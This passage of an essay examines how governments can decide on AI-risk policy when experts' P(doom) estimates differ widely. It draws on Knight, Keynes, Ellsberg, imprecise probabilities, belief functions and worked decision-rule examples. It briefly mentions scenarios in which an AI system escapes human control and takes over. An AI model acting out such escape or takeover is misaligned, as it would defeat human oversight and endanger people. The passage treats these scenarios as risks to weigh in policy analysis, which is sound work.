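Even an accurate forecast can leave out an important question. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power. The prediction may well have been right, but the company did not ask whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. He suspects that swapping P(doom) figures similarly distracts people from discussing how to regulate AI and prevent the worst outcomes. As Harford mentions, the makers of the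 AI forecasting dashboard partly answer this concern by also collecting forecasts we can check, about much smaller disasters.

The argument started again in November, when Nikola Jurkovic of METR published an open letter to his family on Thanksgiving. Faisal reports that, besides his 50% estimate for 2030, which assumes no substantial slowdown, Jurkovic gave a 5% to 20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holiday at the end of 2027, for example because an AI system had escaped human control and taken over. He told his family he had never spent the holiday unsure whether they would all be alive a year later. Few warnings of this kind can be checked so soon, but if people can still celebrate in 2027, that will be only weak evidence against him. It would favour a sceptic's 0.1% estimate over his highest figure, 20%, by 1.25 to 1.

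## Knightian uncertainty and decisions without an agreed probability

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can check most of these forecasts. Economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over how to make such decisions. Some think a person without a well-founded probability should still choose as if she had one, while others have designed rules that don't require settling on one probability.

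### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921), the economist Frank Knight tried to explain why businesses make profits in a competitive market. A nearly constant share of a champagne maker's bottles burst every year, so he can add the loss to his price, as he does with the cost of labour. Insurers do something similar for fires by grouping many buildings. But a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory has too few similar cases to count. Knight used the word "risk" for what we can measure in this way and "uncertainty" for what we can't. He thought profit comes from uncertainty, because measurable losses become ordinary costs.

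Knight thought that people still estimate probabilities when they can't measure them, writing that "a judgment of probability is actually made in such cases". In his example, a manufacturer forms an opinion about a factory and another about how far to trust that opinion, and his decision depends on both. Knight also saw the difference between measuring and estimating as one of degree, since no two buildings are identical and few decisions are entirely without parallels. If there are no similar factories to look at, we can check how often the manufacturer has been right about other things. Forecasting tournaments now do this systematically, though their records provide little evidence about very rare events.

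Knight thought that in a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether we can measure the uncertainty. This is awkward for anyone who uses his distinction to dismiss estimates of extinction risk. Knight added that people rarely see a case as completely isolated, except when their whole fortune or their life is at stake. The champagne maker gains from knowing how many bottles burst because he can spread the loss over thousands of them. Even if we knew the exact probability of human extinction, we could not spread that loss over anything.

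Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, made a similar distinction. He did not count roulette as uncertain, and thought life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. He contrasted these with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the date when a new invention becomes obsolete, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know." People still have to act, so Keynes thought they fall back on conventions. They assume that the future will be like the present, that current prices and opinions correctly reflect future prospects, and that the majority knows better than they do. He warned that views formed in this way can change suddenly and violently because they have little support. A forecaster who starts from the published median for AI risk follows the majority in the same way.

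People who can't calculate a probability may still know which of two things is more likely. A European war began two and a half years after Keynes's article. No formula could have given its probability in 1937, but a careful newspaper reader had good reason to think war more likely than it had been ten years earlier.

### Ellsberg's urn

Keynes thought people behave as if they had worked out the probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that no set of probabilities can explain. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and there are four possible bets:

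| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow". Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. If people prefer red to black because they think it more likely, then r > b. If they prefer "black or yellow" for the same reason, then b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts the first inequality.

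Ellsberg tried these choices on leading economists and statisticians. Some, including Leonard Savage, stuck to their answers after Ellsberg explained that they broke the axioms Savage himself had written. Ellsberg thought that when people have little confidence in their probabilities, they act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest.

He offered a rule that produces this pattern. For each bet, we calculate the expected winnings under our best estimate and under the least favourable mix of balls, then take a weighted average, giving the best estimate more weight the more we trust it. Suppose our best estimate is 30 balls of each colour, and we give it a weight of one half. The bet on red is worth $33 whatever the mix. The bet on black is worth $33 on the best estimate but nothing if there are no black balls, so its value is about $17. "Black or yellow"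 is worth $67 whatever the mix, while "red or yellow" is worth $67 on the best estimate and $33 at worst, for an average of $50.

The statistician Howard Raiffa objected with an example in which a fair coin decides which bet we hold. In one package, heads gives us the bet on red and tails the bet on "black or yellow", the two bets that most people prefer. In the other, heads gives us the bet on black and tails the bet on "red or yellow". Whichever ball is drawn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer a 50% chance of $100. It seems strange to prefer both halves of one package when the packages are equally good. Ellsberg replied that adding the coin changes the problem.

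The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions that people may also dislike unknown odds because they suspect a trick. In real life, someone who offers a bet on an urn may know what is in it. This explanation works less well for AI, because nobody has set the odds. A dislike of unknown odds also doesn't tell us which policy to prefer, since one person may feel it about building very powerful AI and another about an untried worldwide ban.

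### Whether not knowing the odds is reassuring

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that our ignorance about AI's future is a reason not to dwell on the danger. Nobody foresaw where printing or fossil fuels would lead when people began using them, and Cowen thinks the same is true of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks long arguments about the future make people too pessimistic, because it is much easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a changed society would work. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI, though he supports research on making it safe.

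Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander suggests that a better version of Cowen's argument might be that the base rate for things killing humanity is very low. He answers that this is true of past inventions, but that, by his count, every human species that met a more intelligent successor was wiped out by it. His count is doubtful, since some of those species may have evolved into their successors rather than been wiped out by them, but Cowen still gives no reason to prefer inventions as the reference class.

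Cowen might also mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. If we list 100 futures and treat them as equally likely, each has a 1% chance. But we could reduce extinction's chance to 0.5% just by dividing the other futures more finely until the list has 200. The chances of different routes to extinction also add up, so if 30 of the 100 futures end in extinction, its chance is 30%, even though each of those futures is unlikely.

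Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander hardly discusses. Cowen says that we can't choose to stay as we are, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He adds that AI could help with other dangers, and that China may take the lead if the United States holds back. He is right that a government has to compare two uncertain futures. But his agnosticism should apply to benefits as well as harms. He expects the coming changes to do considerably more good than harm, which is the kind of long-range prediction he says nobody can make. Governments can also choose how fast to go, and he gives little reason to think that speed doesn't affect the danger.

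### Ranges instead of single numbers

Both men could give an imprecise probability instead of a single number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example where this seems reasonable. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? We have no statistics on such bags and no theory of such people, so it seems better to answer "between 10% and 80%" than "54%".

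The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an imprecise probability to a committee. Each member has a precise set of probabilities, and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs. When new evidence arrives, every member applies Bayes's theorem. Suppose the members' estimates of an AI catastrophe run from 0.1% to 25%, and we observe something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The lowest estimate rises to 0.4% and the highest to 57%. The range is now more than twice as wide in percentage points, even though every member updated on the same evidence.

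A range of probabilities also lets us distinguish between being undecided and being indifferent. Suppose someone can't choose between $40 and a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste. If she were indifferent, she would take the money once the offer rose to $41. If she is undecided because her range is wide, she may still be unable to choose even when offered $41.

Elga argues that ranges permit foolish choices. He offers two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other, and describes both in advance:

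- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who accepts both bets will gain $5 whether or not it rains. A person with a precise probability always accepts at least one, since A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. Now suppose her probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of A then lies between −$5 and $12.50, and that of B between −$7.50 and $10. Under most rules for deciding with ranges, she may refuse A and then refuse B, giving up a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that, and concludes that a perfectly rational person must have precise probabilities.

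She could avoid the problem by always using the midpoint of her range, 45%. But Elga points out that she would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and the range would not affect what she does. If her evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to support that price.

Some philosophers accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Elga reports that Isaac Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability for two separate decisions. Chandler replied that Elga had given no good reason for making his principle so strong, and that at least one version of imprecise probability satisfies a slightly weaker one. Another possible answer is to judge the two bets together as a plan. Every member of the committee prefers accepting both to refusing both, so the committee can rule out refusing both from the start. But once a person has refused A,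 her range of probabilities does not require her to accept B unless she also has a reason to keep to the plan.

Elga says that a rational person has some precise probability, but he does not say that the evidence permits only one. A sceptic with 0.1% and a worrier with 25% could both meet his standard, and a government listening to them would still have a range of probabilities.

### Belief and plausibility

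Another approach is to separate the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains this with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. We know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence for a star supports a figure of 1/6, which Lohn calls the belief. Up to four sides could have a star, because only two certainly don't, and he calls this figure, 4/6, the plausibility. The gap between the two is our ignorance. If asked for a single probability, we might instead say 1/3, because a third of the sides we have seen have a star.

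Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for catastrophe (C), the evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow from them:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

He applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group from the 2023 discussions, whose initial medians were 0.1% and 25%. He shows that they could have had exactly the same degree of belief:

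| | Evidence for, against, ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.1% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 0.0005 / 0.002 = 25% |

In this case, the groups would agree about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, but the sceptics would have much more evidence against it. These figures are hypothetical, since nobody asked the two groups for their three numbers. The groups' reasons suggest that they did differ in belief, because the concerned group was impressed by the many species that died out after humans arrived. Someone who gives a probability of 25% might also have a lot of evidence on both sides and no ignorance, which Lohn would write as [0.25, 0.75, 0].

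The three numbers show how easily an estimate might change, which a single percentage would not. If both groups learn something that adds 0.0015 to the evidence against catastrophe, and ignorance falls by the same amount, the concerned group's probability drops from 25% to about 14%, while the sceptics' 0.1% barely changes.

But the formula for probability leaves out ignorance completely. Another reasonable formula divides the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which gives the sceptics a probability of 25% and the concerned group 50%. The 250-fold disagreement shrinks to a factor of two, although neither group's evidence has changed.

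There is also no agreed way to combine two people's judgements. Lohn considers two experts who say they are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined belief depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. If they are all ignorance, it is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If they are all evidence against, multiplying the experts' figures gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe and 0.29 for conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves the belief in catastrophe at 3%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%.

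| The experts' remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same papers. When experts share evidence, Lohn suggests another method, which gives a result between the two experts' figures. Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when the experts disagree strongly. In a famous example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion, while each gives a brain tumour 1%. The rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out.

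Lohn accepts that the three numbers are still judgements about something nobody can measure, and that experts may be worse at giving them than at giving probabilities, which they have practised more. His main recommendation is the modest one that officials who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. This seems worthwhile, but officials should be careful with plausibility. Almost anything we know little about is highly plausible in this sense, including an alien landing, so a government can't tell from a high figure where to spend its money.

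### One decision under several rules

Suppose a government can pay 1 for a measure that halves the risk of a loss of 100. The units could be billions of dollars or anything else, as long as a loss twice as large is twice as bad. If the risk is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of 50p, so it pays for itself when 50p is more than 1, which means when p is more than 2%. The government's advisers put the risk anywhere from 0.1% to 25%:

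| | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the measure | 0.1 | 25 |
| Expected loss with it, including its cost | 1.05 | 13.5 |
| Gain from the measure | −0.95 | +11.5 |

To use expected value, the government has to turn the range into one number. At the midpoint, 12.55%, the measure is well worth its cost, but at the geometric mean, 1.6%, it is slightly too expensive. A better method is to weight each estimate by how likely that adviser is to be right. If the 25% estimate gets a weight of w and the 0.1% estimate gets the rest, the average risk is above 2% whenever w is more than about 7.6%. The government should therefore refuse the measure only if it is more than about 92% confident in the low estimate.

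Under a **worst-case rule**, the government compares the highest expected losses in the range, 25 without the measure and 13.5 with it, and buys the measure. The low estimate doesn't affect the result. The government would buy the measure even at a price of 12, although at a risk of 0.1% the measure would prevent an expected loss of only 0.05. A stricter version of the rule uses the worst possible loss instead of the highest expected loss. That loss is 100 without the measure and 101 with it, since halving a risk doesn't remove it. The government would then refuse the measure, even if the risk were 90%.

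**Robust rules** favour options that do reasonably well across the whole range of estimates. One is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse the chosen option turns out than the best one would have. The largest regret from buying the measure is 0.95 and from refusing it 11.5, so the government buys. Another is to change policy only if every estimate in the range favours the change. Under this rule the government refuses, because at 0.1% the measure costs more than its expected benefit. It would accept a version that cost less than 0.05.

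The size of the loss can matter more than the choice of rule. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, the measure is worthwhile at any risk above 0.02%, and the advisers no longer disagree about buying it. But this argument can go too far. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people treat extinction as an almost limitless loss because it would prevent all future lives. Preventing it would then be everyone's top priority, however small the probability. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else.

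### When the measure may do harm

So far we have assumed that the measure causes no harm beyond its cost. If it also causes an expected harm of 5, for example by delaying useful medicines, it is worth taking only if the risk is above 12%. If the expected harm is more than 11.5, the measure isn't worth taking even at a risk of 25%.

The measure might also increase the risk that it is supposed to reduce. A national ban, for example, could move research to countries that take less care. Suppose the measure will either halve the risk or raise it by half. The threshold then depends on how confident we are that it works:

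| Chance that the measure halves the risk | It pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 80% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 55% | 20% |
| 50% or less | Never |

An official who is only 55% sure that a ban would help needs to know more about bans before worrying whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

The worst-case rule now gives the opposite answer. If the risk is 25% and the measure raises it by half, the expected loss is 38.5, compared with 25 if the government does nothing, so the government rejects the measure. Minimising regret also leads it to reject the measure, since the largest regret is 13.5 from acting and 11.5 from not acting. People often recommend these rules as cautious, but the option they lead to depends on which possible harms we include. If we also included the chance that doing nothing lets an AI race get out of control, the answer could change again.

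### How confidence affects the decision

One weakness of expected value is that a single probability doesn't show how much we could learn by waiting. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue, in work that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, that two forecasts with the same probability can have very different implications for policy. Friedman and Zeckhauser assess confidence in a forecast by how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts do poorly on the first two.

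The possibility of new information can change what the government should do. Suppose the government estimates the risk at 2.59%. If no study could change that estimate, it should buy the measure now, for an expected gain of 0.295. But suppose the estimate averages a 10% chance that the risk is 25% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%, and a quick study would show which is right. If the government waits for the study, it will buy the measure only if the risk is 25%. The gain would then be 11.5, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.1 × 11.5, or 1.15. This is 0.855 more than the expected gain from buying now, so the government should be willing to pay up to 0.855 for the study. Nobody has found such an informative study for AI, but one that moved the estimates only part of the way could still be worth some money if the measure is expensive.

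### Policies for a wide range of risks

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, so choosing them doesn't require an agreed probability. In our example, such a measure has side benefits that cover its cost. Better computer security might qualify, because it would reduce ordinary crime even if no AI system ever tried to escape.

To see whether such a policy is enough if the risk is high, compare two measures:

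| | Cost | Side benefit | Cut in the risk | Net gain at 0.1% | Net gain at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap measure | 1 | 1.2 | One tenth | 0.21 | 2.7 |
| Strong measure | 3 | 0 | One half | −2.95 | 9.5 |

The cheap measure has some benefit at every probability, but the strong one is better whenever the risk is above 8%. A government that considers only policies like the cheap measure is acting as if the risk were below 8%. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is therefore a good way to choose what to do first, but a government can't use it to decide when to stop.

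The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* that even a 1% chance of building artificial superintelligence within a decade is reason enough for urgent research and precautions. Such an AI would be far more capable than people, and he thinks we can't be confident that humanity would long survive it. He expects that someone will eventually build one, and says we should give this at least a 1% chance of happening within five years.

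A critic replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, because current AI can't recognise what it doesn't know and efficiently teach itself the missing skills. The critic quoted Ada Lovelace's 1843 warning against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do. The first general-purpose digital computer was not ready until 1945. Chappell answered that Lovelace could have been about 99% sure that progress would soon stall and still have thought rapid progress more likely in her time than in an ordinary decade. He thinks superintelligence is much more likely in a decade when AI has surprised almost everyone. AI has continued to progress faster than most forecasters expected, which makes a chance far below 1% very hard to defend now.

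Chappell's argument shows that the risk deserves attention, but it supports only some precautions. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, the overall risk is 0.1%. Halving that risk is worth 0.05 if the loss is 100, and 5 if the loss is 10,000. Chappell says that the form of the response needs further discussion, and that he is mainly answering people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

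The critic also doubted that safety research does any good, arguing that nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the research did no good, it would not be worth paying for at any level of risk. Chappell said he didn't know enough about the research to judge.
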